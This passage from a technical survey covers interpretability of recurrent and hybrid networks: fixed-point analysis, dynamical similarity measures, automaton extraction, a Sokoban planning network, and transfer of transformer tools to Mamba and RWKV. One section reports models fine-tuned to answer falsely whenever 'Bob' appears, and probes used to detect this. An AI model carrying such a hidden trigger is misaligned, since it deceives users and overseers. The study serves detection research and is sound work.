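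e_t = E(s_{t−1})

s_t = e_t + J(e_t)·(s_{t−1} − e_t) + J_in(e_t)·(x_t − x*)

E is a small network that outputs the point e_t around which to linearise. Both Jacobians come from the main network's weights. Training minimises four quantities together: the task error of the network, the task error of the linear model, the distance between their states, and how far the network's update would move e_t. Minimising the last pushes e_t towards a fixed or slow point.

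On the three-bit memory task, the resulting model made much less error running through whole sequences unaided than the standard method did when restarted from the true state at every step. On a second task, the network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, depending on a context cue. The model found a separate line attractor for each context. Smith and colleagues also fitted the model to recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements, and it learned a single linear rule that applied throughout every trial.

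Joint training can change the network it is supposed to explain. An ordinary network trained on the three-bit task had eight attractors with saddles between them. The jointly trained network had eight marginally stable points, with eigenvalues close to 1, and more marginal points in place of the saddles. This happened even when joint training started from the ordinary network's trained weights. On the context task, the solution stayed essentially the same. The method therefore suits someone free to train a more readable network, but anyone explaining a model already in use would need to compare its fixed points before and after joint training.

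### One task, several mechanisms

A convincing explanation of one network may not apply to another. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) shows that networks with identical training settings can learn qualitatively different solutions to the same task. Fixed-point searches continue to reveal such cases, as in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), which examines networks that switch between two rhythms.

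On some standard tasks, by contrast, ordinary training nearly always arrives at the same solution. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks on the context task, and all of them used line attractors. They then trained new networks with a penalty for internal activity that linearly predicted an ordinary network's activity. The new networks still solved the task, but with oscillations. Their fixed points were unstable and did not directly store the running total. On the three-bit task, the first network trained with this penalty had no attractor at any of the eight memory states.

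The ordinary networks usually did better under the conditions they had trained on, while the alternatives sometimes did better when noise was high. Because it took a special penalty to produce the alternatives, they aren't evidence that attractors are rare. But an analyst still has to check for attractors, since solving a memory task doesn't prove that a network has them.

A related result in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) raises doubts about reading memory from eigenvalues at all. In linear networks that had to reproduce a number after a delay, keeping the weights small favoured a single persistent direction, much like a line attractor, while keeping the activity low favoured something closer to a chain, in which the signal passes through many directions in turn and grows just in time for the output.

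In the idealised chain of N directions, every eigenvalue corresponds to a memory length of only 1/N of the delay. Judging by the eigenvalues, a network with 100 directions would forget a hundred times too fast to do its task. The most active directions were also not the ones that most influenced the output. Most of these studies view fixed points in the two or three directions of greatest variation, so they may miss directions that matter more to the output.

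### Comparing dynamics between networks

To find out how much solutions vary, researchers need a measure of distance between the dynamics of two networks. The most common one is Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which dates from 2023 and remains in use, for example in *Pixels over Symbols* (2026). It records each network's states over time, stacks successive states together, and fits a matrix A that predicts the next stack from the current one. The distance between networks X and Y is then

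d = min_C ‖A_X − C·A_Y·C⁻¹‖

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections. If two scalar models have no input and the analyst skips the stacking, the matrices are just the two values of a. Models with 0.9 and 0.5 are then 0.4 apart, and doubling every state of one model makes no difference.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, used DSA in a study of 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. On harder tasks, such as those with more bits to remember, independently trained networks had more similar dynamics but less similar weights. Larger networks were more similar in both dynamics and weights. This is encouraging for generalising from one network, because the early studies used small networks and easy tasks, where solutions may vary most.

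Researchers disagree about how far to trust such distances. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA* that two systems have the same dynamics if relabelling the states of one turns it into the other, and that many valid relabellings are neither rotations nor reflections. For example, the systems u → 0.9u, v → 0.5v and u → 0.9u + v, v → 0.5v have the same dynamics, because using u + 2.5v as the first coordinate of the second system turns it into the first. Yet the formula puts them 0.85 apart, which is further apart than it puts the scalar models that forget at different rates.

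The reverse error is also possible. Godara and colleagues give examples of systems that no relabelling can match but whose operators (the infinite-dimensional counterparts of A) are equivalent under a generalised rotation. A DSA distance, whether small or large, therefore doesn't establish whether two networks compute in the same way. It is also unclear how much of the variation that Huang and colleagues measured came from the choice of coordinates.

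Their alternative searches only among candidate relabellings. They tested it on a family of systems, each described by a single number, while increasingly distorting the coordinates. The correlation between DSA's distances and the undistorted ones fell below 0.5, while the correlation for their own measure stayed close to 1. But the candidates they supplied included the right relabelling, which nobody could ensure for a real network. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) instead learns a nonlinear map between the two state spaces.

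Inputs also complicate DSA, because a difference between two networks' inputs can look like a difference between the networks themselves. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a version that separates the two. According to *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026), the method fits one matrix to the effect of the previous state and another to the effect of the input, then compares both between the networks. For the scalar model, these would be a and b.

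### Larger models

Most of the networks in these studies have between 100 and 1,000 units. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and were unsure whether their method would help with harder ones, since the task affects how many dimensions the state uses. But training on more tasks does not necessarily make the state more tangled. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained recurrent networks to make many classifications at once from two underlying quantities. The networks stored their estimates of both quantities on a sheet of resting states, the two-dimensional counterpart of a line attractor. The map-learning method for comparing state spaces can also locate saddles and similar structures in high-dimensional models.

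Vafidis and colleagues found similarly well-separated representations in small GPT-2-style transformers. The search for fixed points is harder to apply to transformers, because their store of keys and values keeps growing and so can never return to an earlier state. Looped transformers fit the method's assumptions better because they update a fixed-size state while the input stays the same, although that state may end up in a cycle instead of at a fixed point.

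## Recovering the algorithm a recurrent network runs

A map of fixed points shows where a network's state settles, but it doesn't give a rule for how the network will respond to every input. Some researchers therefore look for a program or machine that can be run on the same inputs as the network. If the two give different answers, the explanation is wrong for that input.

For networks that read symbols, the usual choice is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). Each state is labelled "accept" or "reject", and the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. For example, a DFA with two states can recognise strings with an even number of 1s. It starts in the accepting state, switches state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0.

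A recurrent network that accepts or rejects strings has the same parts as a finite automaton, except that its hidden state can take infinitely many values. In the 1990s, researchers extracted automata from these networks by dividing the space of hidden states into cells and treating each cell as one state. But with 50 hidden units, even splitting each unit's range in two gives 2^50 cells, or about 10^15.

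### Querying the network

*Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022) describes a method, first presented in 2018, that divides the space only where necessary. The method relies on L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown DFA through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed DFA is right and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, a string that the DFA gets wrong. In a worked example in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), the target language contains the strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. An early proposed DFA wrongly rejects "bb", and L* uses that string to build a better one.

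The network can answer membership queries, since the analyst only has to run it on the string. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues answer them with a rough map of the hidden states:

1. Treat the whole space of hidden states as one region.
2. Starting from the empty string, follow the network and the proposed DFA in parallel, one symbol at a time, and note which DFA state goes with each region. Don't continue from a region already explored.
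3. If the network and the DFA classify a string differently, return it to L* as a counterexample.
4. If two strings lead to the same region but to different DFA states, find an ending that the DFA accepts after one string and rejects after the other. Run the network on both extended strings.
5. If the DFA is wrong about either, return that string as a counterexample. If it is right about both, the region is too coarse, so split it and start the walk again.
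6. Accept the DFA when the walk finishes without a conflict.

As an example, take the scalar model with a = 1 and b = 1, so that its state h simply counts the 1s. Suppose it accepts a string if h is 0 or 2. On strings with at most three 1s, it looks like a perfect detector of even numbers. L* submits the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11, and from the answers it proposes the two-state DFA. If each split falls halfway between two states, the equivalence query goes like this:

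| Strings in the same region | Network | Proposed DFA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, 1 | accept, reject | accept, reject | split at h = 0.5 |
| 1, 11 | reject, accept | reject, accept | split at h = 1.5 |
| 11, 111 | accept, reject | accept, reject | split at h = 2.5 |
| 111, 1111 | reject, reject | reject, accept | counterexample: 1111 |

With this counterexample, L* arrives at a DFA with four states, one each for inputs with zero, one, two, and three or more 1s. The next walk finds no conflict. The extra states show that the network never learned to distinguish even from odd counts.

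### Perfect scores on the wrong language

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on 180 networks that had learned small, randomly generated languages. Where the networks had perfect test accuracy, the extracted DFAs matched their outputs on every sampled string, including strings of 1,000 symbols. The method usually finished within its 30-second limit. Cutting every unit's range in two produced DFAs with as many as 100,000 states in 500 seconds, and many of these DFAs still lacked the transitions needed to process long strings.

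The results were more informative when a network had learned something other than the intended language. One network was trained to recognise valid email addresses of a simple form, a language that a DFA with 13 states can recognise. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. After about three minutes, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, but it agreed with the network on the training strings hardly better than chance. A search using random strings found none of these errors in 400 seconds.

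Another network was trained to accept strings of letters and parentheses only if the parentheses were balanced, and it scored 100% on its roughly 44,600 training strings. The counterexamples led L* to build DFAs that handled increasingly deep nesting, up to eight levels, and then the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Some growth in the DFAs was inevitable because no DFA can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth. Recognising the email language requires no such growth, so the large DFA extracted from the email network reflects what that network had learned.

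A perfect test score is therefore weak evidence about the rule a network has learned. Zero errors in 2,000 strings gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.15%, but only for strings drawn the same way. The invalid addresses in the email data were random strings and altered versions of valid ones, so they would seldom include something like "25.net".

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, show that recurrent networks with perfect training scores can differ in whether they generalize to longer strings. They trained networks to tell whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s and extracted an automaton at each stage of training, treating hidden states that coincided as one state. In a network trained on all strings of up to ten symbols, the automaton first grew into a tree with a separate branch for every string. Once the training error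 reached zero, states merged until the automaton was finite, and the network then worked on strings of any length. Networks with too little training data or too large initial weights also fitted their training strings but stayed at chance on strings of 100 symbols.

### What agreement guarantees

A counterexample is conclusive because the analyst can run the network on it and see the error. Agreement proves much less, because the rough map can't guarantee correct answers to L*'s equivalence queries. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that L* is correct, but the algorithm still needs those answers to be correct.

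Suppose a network's state starts at 1. Each 1 in the input multiplies the state by −0.99, each 0 leaves it unchanged, and the network accepts if the final state is above −0.01. A single split between positive and negative states removes every conflict, so the method accepts the two-state DFA for even numbers of 1s. But the state shrinks in magnitude with every 1, and after 459 of them it is −0.0099, so the network accepts a string that the DFA rejects. The method misses this because its walk stopped long before that point, once it had explored both regions.

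Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee equivalence. To keep the method from stopping too early, they make the first split much finer than the later ones and check some extra strings. When they removed these safeguards, the method usually accepted the first DFA that L* proposed. The extracted DFAs agreed with the networks on only 54% to 75% of strings in most settings, although the method had found no conflict.

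L* is guaranteed to propose the smallest DFA that fits the answers so far. If that DFA is large, the network's behaviour is at least that complex, but a small DFA may only mean that the search ended too soon.

Even a DFA that matches the network on every string describes only the network's behaviour. Van Rossem and Saxe's trained network had far more than two internal states, but many were interchangeable, so the researchers could merge them into the two-state DFA. The small DFA correctly describes the task the network performs, but someone who wants to edit the network needs to know about the duplicate states.

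### A network that plans its moves

Researchers have tried to find the algorithms that some networks run by examining their weights and activations. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

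The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move does. It has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before every move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already used probes to show that a network of this design plans ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues found they could read the plan directly from single channels.

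They call these path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square. Of the 96 channels, 20 hold planned box movements, 10 hold player movements, and 29 combine several directions. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square.

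The network builds the plan with kernels, small grids of weights that compute each square's new value from the squares around it. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board place the first fragments of the plan next to boxes and targets. Plan extension kernels then lengthen these fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. The kernels that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn a corner, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

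Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels that extend a plan also carry these values back along it, which erases the blocked part and allows another route to replace it. In one level, the chain from the target went straight past a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall, and the route that branched off at the junction replaced the blocked one and met the chain from the box. When two routes compete at the same square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the strongest dominates.

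### Testing the account

To test whether path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues reset channels to stop them carrying information from one step to the next, while still letting them respond to the current board. Resetting the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while resetting the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the gap, since resetting 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

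They also edited channels at 10,000 points in play to make the network choose a different move. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases and editing the player channels in 53.2%, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits based on earlier probes. The player channels probably scored lower because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves where the player was pushing one. Editing the channels that pass the next move to the output worked about 99% of the time, but this is much weaker evidence of planning, since any network that chooses moves must represent its next move somewhere.

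The evidence on pruning is more mixed. In 512 levels, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for planned squares that lost more than half their value right after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for the short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in short-term channels also help to choose between routes and avoid dead ends. They didn't filter out those cases, so it is unclear how much of the short-term pruning works as described.

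The explanation also made it possible to fix a failure. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and on much larger boards its plans faded before reaching their goal. If the extension kernels are responsible, stronger weights should carry plans further. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 raised the largest zigzag level the network could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. A factor of 1.4 could leave the plan stuck in a loop.

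In another test, the researchers gave the network two half-finished plans, one for a path of 13 squares and one for a path of 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer path, although the training reward had penalised every extra move. It normally finds short paths because they connect sooner, so its usual preference for them comes from the way it searches and not from a stored measure of length. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and they regard this behaviour as a harmless case of its goal differing from the one in training.

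They found the same main structures in four more networks trained from different random starting points. But they couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Sometimes moving the player by one square changes which plan wins, for no reason they could identify. They describe parts of an algorithm but don't provide a complete program that plays as the network does, so an analyst can't automatically search for levels where the program and the network disagree, as Weiss and colleagues do with strings.

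### From small tasks to language models

Both studies dealt with small, closed tasks. The languages had at most 38 symbols, and Sokoban has four moves and a fully visible board. The researchers also knew the rules, so they could recognise a correct algorithm or a mistake. Ordinary language has neither advantage. A DFA needs a transition for every symbol from every state, so a DFA with just 100 states and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 5 million transitions to determine.

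The first step towards language models was to turn predictions into yes-or-no answers. Weiss and colleagues did this for small recurrent networks by accepting a string only if the network gave every token, and the end of the string, at least a minimum probability. For a language with three kinds of brackets, the extracted DFA grew steadily to 26 states and then jumped to 47, because the network had begun to accept wrongly nested brackets. The result depends on the chosen minimum, which determines which strings count as accepted.

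In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) queried GPT-2, an early transformer language model, to learn an automaton that gives a probability for each next symbol. To keep the problem small, they used a second automaton to limit what the model could write, for example to a list of professions after "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in". They could compare the learned automaton with the model only on sampled strings, and the probabilities varied considerably with how the tokenizer split words into tokens. The learned automaton therefore describes the model together with its tokenizer and the imposed limits.

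The more recent *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small automata from records of the steps that language-model agents take, without examining the network itself. It uses these automata to predict the next step or a coming failure. This can help someone monitor an agent, but it doesn't reveal the computation that produced the steps.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained small GPT-2-style transformers to track which of 60 states a system was in after a series of changes. The models wrote down every intermediate state (chain of thought). In the feed-forward part of the last layer, which processes each position separately, 90% of the neurons could be matched to a particular state, compared with about 80% in the layer before. This is good evidence for an automaton, but one that keeps its current state in the written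 text, where the model reads it again at the next step, whereas a recurrent network has to keep it in the hidden state.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover whole programs from trained transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions and combining what they contain. The method translates the transformer into a program, removes the parts that have little effect on the output, and replaces the rest with simple standard operations where possible. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the direct translation would have over 16 million lines. Pruning reduced it to three lines that count the characters and output the most common one.

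Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it matches the model's answers on at least 90% of sampled inputs. By this standard, they recovered programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which models also worked on inputs longer than those in training, and for 9 of 14 formal languages. They recovered none for the three tasks and three languages on which models failed on longer inputs. They argue that such models probably contain no short program. If so, the method works best on models that have learned a general rule and helps less with a model like the email classifier, which is inspected to find hidden errors. A program could also meet the 90% standard while missing errors as rare as that classifier's.

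Each of these models was small and trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple program, because its training data vary too much. They consider it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks. One candidate is the induction head, a mechanism already found in language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Their method recovered this mechanism from a small transformer trained to copy strings, but they have not yet tried the method on a language model.

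## Carrying transformer tools over to recurrent and hybrid language models

Nobody can yet reduce a whole language model to a program, so researchers who study recurrent language models mostly ask narrower questions, such as where a model stores a fact or which layers a task depends on. Tools for answering these questions already exist for transformers, and on one view, most of them also work on other sequence models once adapted.

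The architecture of recurrent models gives some reason to expect transformer tools to carry over. In a transformer, every token has a residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent language models, have one too. A probe or steering vector applied to the residual stream works the same way whether the layers use attention or recurrence.

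### What has to change

A transformer stores separate keys and values for each past token (the KV cache), so an analyst can replace what one token contributed and leave the rest alone. A recurrent layer merges past tokens into a single state. In the scalar example with a = 0.5, the readings 4, 0 and 2 gave the states 4, 2 and 3. If an analyst replaces the second state with a 6 from another sequence, the final state becomes 5. That swap replaces the contributions of both earlier readings, so it can't show which of them mattered. But it does replace the layer's entire past in one step, which is useful for other experiments.

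A recurrent layer also has no attention weights to inspect. An analyst can compute the implied weights that Ali and colleagues derived for Mamba, but can't edit them directly, because the model never computes them. Attention steering, for example, adds a bias to a transformer's attention scores to make it attend more or less to chosen tokens. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) adapts this method to Gated DeltaNet, the form of linear attention in the Qwen3.5 models. Each token in Gated DeltaNet has a write gate β between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the token changes the state. The adapted method multiplies β by a factor α to suppress a token, and raises it to β + ρ(1 − β) to amplify one. If β is 0.4 and both α and ρ are 0.5, suppression lowers the gate to 0.2 and amplification raises it to 0.7. The gates have to be changed while the model reads the prompt, because the state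 doesn't store the tokens separately.

### Steering, lenses and probes

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the first broad test in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trying three methods on Mamba and RWKV.

Contrastive steering starts from pairs of answers to two-choice questions, one showing a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference between the pairs' residual streams at the answer letter. One study compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

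They also computed the same difference for the hidden state and called the result state steering. Combining it with ordinary steering added little, perhaps because changing the residual stream already alters the state. But state steering needs only one intervention, at the end of the prompt, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector at every token the model generates. A vector computed from "Use French" minus "Write in English" made RWKV tell a story about dogs in French.

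The tuned lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. A learned linear map converts that layer's residual stream into the format of the last layer, and the model's output layer turns the result into token probabilities. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth. The older logit lens, which has no learned map, did much worse in Mamba's early layers. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the logit lens decodes an early layer to the current input token, which an analyst could mistake for a prediction.

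For the third test, the researchers fine-tuned Mamba and the transformer BTLM to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and true ones when "Alice" did. They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether these could find the true answer to hard Bob questions. The published version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), reports that a logistic regression probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the probes to flag Bob prompts as unusual worked slightly better on BTLM (0.84) than on Mamba (0.79).

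Paulo and colleagues concluded that transformer interpretability tools work largely "out-of-the-box" on recurrent models. However, most of their tests used the residual stream, which both architectures have. They did not try methods that trace a computation from one part of the model to another, which is where the architectures differ.

### Facts in Mamba

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, did try such methods, using Mamba-2.8B and a transformer of the same size, Pythia-2.8B. They began with activation patching. For the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", the model predicts "basketball", and with Pelé as the subject it predicts "soccer". They ran the Pelé prompt with one activation from the Jordan prompt and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" came back:

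effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

Across 400 facts, the effect was large at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in transformers. But in a transformer, the feed-forward layers matter mainly at the subject and attention matters mainly at the end of the prompt. Mamba has no separate feed-forward layers. The outputs of its state space component behaved like attention, but no component had strong effects only at the subject.

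That left no obvious target for ROME, which inserts a new fact through a small change to one feed-forward weight matrix. Sharma and colleagues therefore tried it on each of the three large projection matrices in a Mamba layer, using 2,000 invented facts. Edits to any of the three worked over a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output matrix worked best. The gate's matrix had seemed the closest match to a feed-forward layer in the patching results, but edits to it failed abruptly at some middle layers.

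They also checked whether a single linear function could replace the model's computation of a relation, such as the one between an athlete and their sport. The function gave the right answer for more than half the facts in 10 of 26 relations for Mamba and in 11 for Pythia.

Attention knock-out was the hardest tool to adapt. In a transformer, an analyst can block one token's attention to another without changing any other connection. Mamba mixes each token with its recent neighbours through a convolution and then applies a nonlinear function, so an analyst can't cleanly subtract one token's contribution to another. Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average value, which blocks information from that token to all later ones. Blocking the tokens outside the subject in early and middle layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to half.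 Blocking the subject lowered that probability in the earliest layers and again in layers 43 to 48. The information flow looks much like a transformer's, but this cruder intervention can't show whether information from the subject reaches the final token directly or through the tokens in between.

### Names in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for a circuit, the set of components that carries out a task. In a typical prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, then Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the correct next word is "Lucas". A 370-million-parameter Mamba with 48 layers gets about 96% of these prompts right.

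When the researchers replaced layer inputs with those from a prompt with a different name, layers 0 and 39 mattered most. To find out which layers move information between tokens, they fed altered input to every layer's convolution, then restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first, and only layers 39 and 15 were in every final set. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it seems to work mostly within each token.

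The convolution in layer 39 shifts each name one token forward, so "Isaac" enters the state at the comma that follows it. Patching the state at the name would therefore have almost no effect. Knowing this, the researchers could replace one name with another. They averaged the input to the state for each name, then subtracted the old name's average and added the new name's. The model then preferred the new name in more than 95% of cases.

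This worked less well when Ensign and Garriga-Alonso overwrote a name's second mention with an average from its first. Some earlier layer must therefore already mark repeated names, but they did not establish how. They also did not work out how the later layers turn the output of layer 39, the bottleneck, into a name.

### Reading and writing the recurrent state

A tool that reads only the residual stream can miss what the model has stored. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tested this with a Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in an activation changes the final residual stream, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. This gives a linear map that turns the activation into a ranking of tokens, without training on labelled concepts. They computed one map for the residual stream and another for the recurrent state.

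Each test prompt required an intermediate concept that was not itself the answer, and the score, from 0 to 1, measured how highly the lens ranked that concept. On Mamba-2, the state gave higher scores than the residual stream in all six kinds of task, including order of operations in arithmetic (0.80 versus 0.46) and typo correction (0.71 versus 0.30). Combining the two readings raised scores further in most tasks.

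Wang and Reid found that their directions could detect a concept in a model and push it into the output, but were much less reliable for redirecting the reasoning that depends on it. For example, if a model is working out the language of Brazil, replacing "Brazil" with "Mexico" inside it should change the answer to Spanish. Instead, edited models often output the new concept itself, in this case "Mexico".

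Sparse autoencoders needed a new shape. The state of a Gated DeltaNet layer is a matrix, to which each token adds the product of two vectors, a key and a value. A feature from an ordinary SAE doesn't have this form, so an analyst can't substitute it for a single write. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained an SAE whose features do have it. Suppose an analyst adds a small amount ε of the feature v·wᵀ to the state at step s. The score of a given token at a later step t then changes by approximately

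ε · (α_{s+1}·…·α_t) · ⟨w, q_t⟩ · ⟨v, u⟩

The first bracket multiplies the intervening forget gates to give the share of the addition that survives, as the product of the a's did in the scalar version of Mamba. The second bracket measures how strongly the query q_t reads the feature, and the third measures how much the feature points towards the token's output vector u. For the eight features Young checked, the formula accounted for a median of 98% of the variation in measured effects.

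Young also replaced single writes in Qwen3.5-0.8B with the most active feature. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this kept the model's output closer to normal than deleting the write did. The figure for Mamba-2 was 88.1%. However, replacement can beat deletion and still change the output substantially. In one layer, its median divergence from the normal output was 2.07, compared with 2.82 for deletion. On the larger Qwen3.5-4B, replacement did no better than chance. Retraining the SAE from a different random start reproduced fewer than 1% of the individual features, so the features it finds depend heavily on the training run.

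SAEs also complicate comparisons between architectures. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses a dictionary of 12,288 features for Mamba and one of 32,768 for the transformer. The paper acknowledges the mismatch but argues that the structure it finds in Mamba comes from the architecture. Without dictionaries of similar size, it is hard to rule out that some of the difference comes from the SAEs.

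### Better scores as evidence

A correct explanation of a model might help someone improve it. For example, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) identifies what it calls bottlenecks in state-space models. Amplifying the activations there raised scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

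For Mamba-130M, the procedure went like this:

1. Measure how each layer uses its parameters. An entropy measure peaked at layer 20, which the researchers took as the sign of a bottleneck.
2. Within that layer, select the "subspaces" whose activity varies most across texts. This kept 668 of 768.
3. Set each of these to zero in turn and record the change in next-token accuracy.
4. Multiply the 435 that cost at least 2% by 5, and another 155 with little effect either way by 2. These factors gave the best results on a general text corpus.

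The intervention amplifies 590 of the 768 subspaces (77%), which is hard to reconcile with a small bottleneck. Searching for the best multipliers could also have raised scores even if the diagnosis were wrong, because a model may work better with a stronger signal at some layer.

The control experiments should help decide this, but they raise another problem. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, amplifying other layers or random subspaces lowered the score. Amplifying the selected subspaces in layer 20 gave 72.5%, the same score as the unmodified model, but elsewhere the paper reports a gain of 17.5% on IFEval, which it describes as the largest. Sunku Mohan and colleagues also retrained Mamba with a modified design and got better results on long texts, but they didn't test the design's seven changes separately.

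Higher scores are therefore weak evidence for this explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues' repair of the Sokoban network is stronger evidence for their account of the mechanism, because that account implied which weights to strengthen and which failure this would fix.

### Separating the two memories of a hybrid

In a hybrid model, an analyst can replace either the KV cache or the recurrent state and leave the other unchanged. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find out what each contributes. In split-prefill, the researchers save both memories after the model reads a context. They then restore only one, leaving the other empty, before the model reads a question. In state-swap, the model reads two different contexts, and the researchers combine the KV cache from the first with the recurrent state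 from the second.

They gave the models four small tasks: looking up a value in a dictionary, finding an item by its position in a list, obeying an instruction to answer in a certain language, and keeping up a persona such as a pirate. The shares of successful answers for two of the nine hybrids show both the main pattern and its limits:

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B, both | KV cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-34B, both | KV cache only | State only |
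|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| List position | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Persona | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Exact recall depended on the KV cache in every model. Language depended mostly on the recurrent state. Persona did too, except in the two larger Falcon models. Afendulev and colleagues also attribute the tone of an answer to the recurrent state, but they measured only language and persona.

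Given only the KV cache, Qwen3.5-9B could usually name the language it had been told to use but still answered in English. Given only the recurrent state, models tended to retain the gist of a list without its exact words. After a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B wrongly identified related words such as "sleep" as being on the list in 87% of cases, compared with 10% for unrelated words.

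Split-prefill creates a condition that never arises in normal use, where the two memories usually develop together, and this mismatch could cause some of the failures. State-swap is a fairer test because both memories come from real contexts. When the two contexts contained different dictionaries and different language instructions, the value in the answer came from the KV cache in nearly every case. The answer's language followed the recurrent state in 99% to 100% of cases for the smaller Qwen models and Falcon-H1-3B, but in only about 71% for Falcon-H1-34B.

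Such experiments can also fail without warning. In much of the public code for hybrids, the model uses a restored recurrent state only if it then reads one token at a time. If it reads the question in one block, the code starts from an empty state, and the test measures a model with no context. Afendulev and colleagues therefore checked that the restored state changed the output before recording results, and found that in one model it initially made no difference.

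### How recurrent layers take part in retrieval

These results don't rule out a role for recurrent layers in exact recall, because in split-prefill those layers still process the question and lack only their record of the context. *Who Asks, Who Answers* reports that removing just the first linear attention layer from the hybrids it studies cut dictionary lookup to 5% or less, even with all the ordinary attention layers in place.

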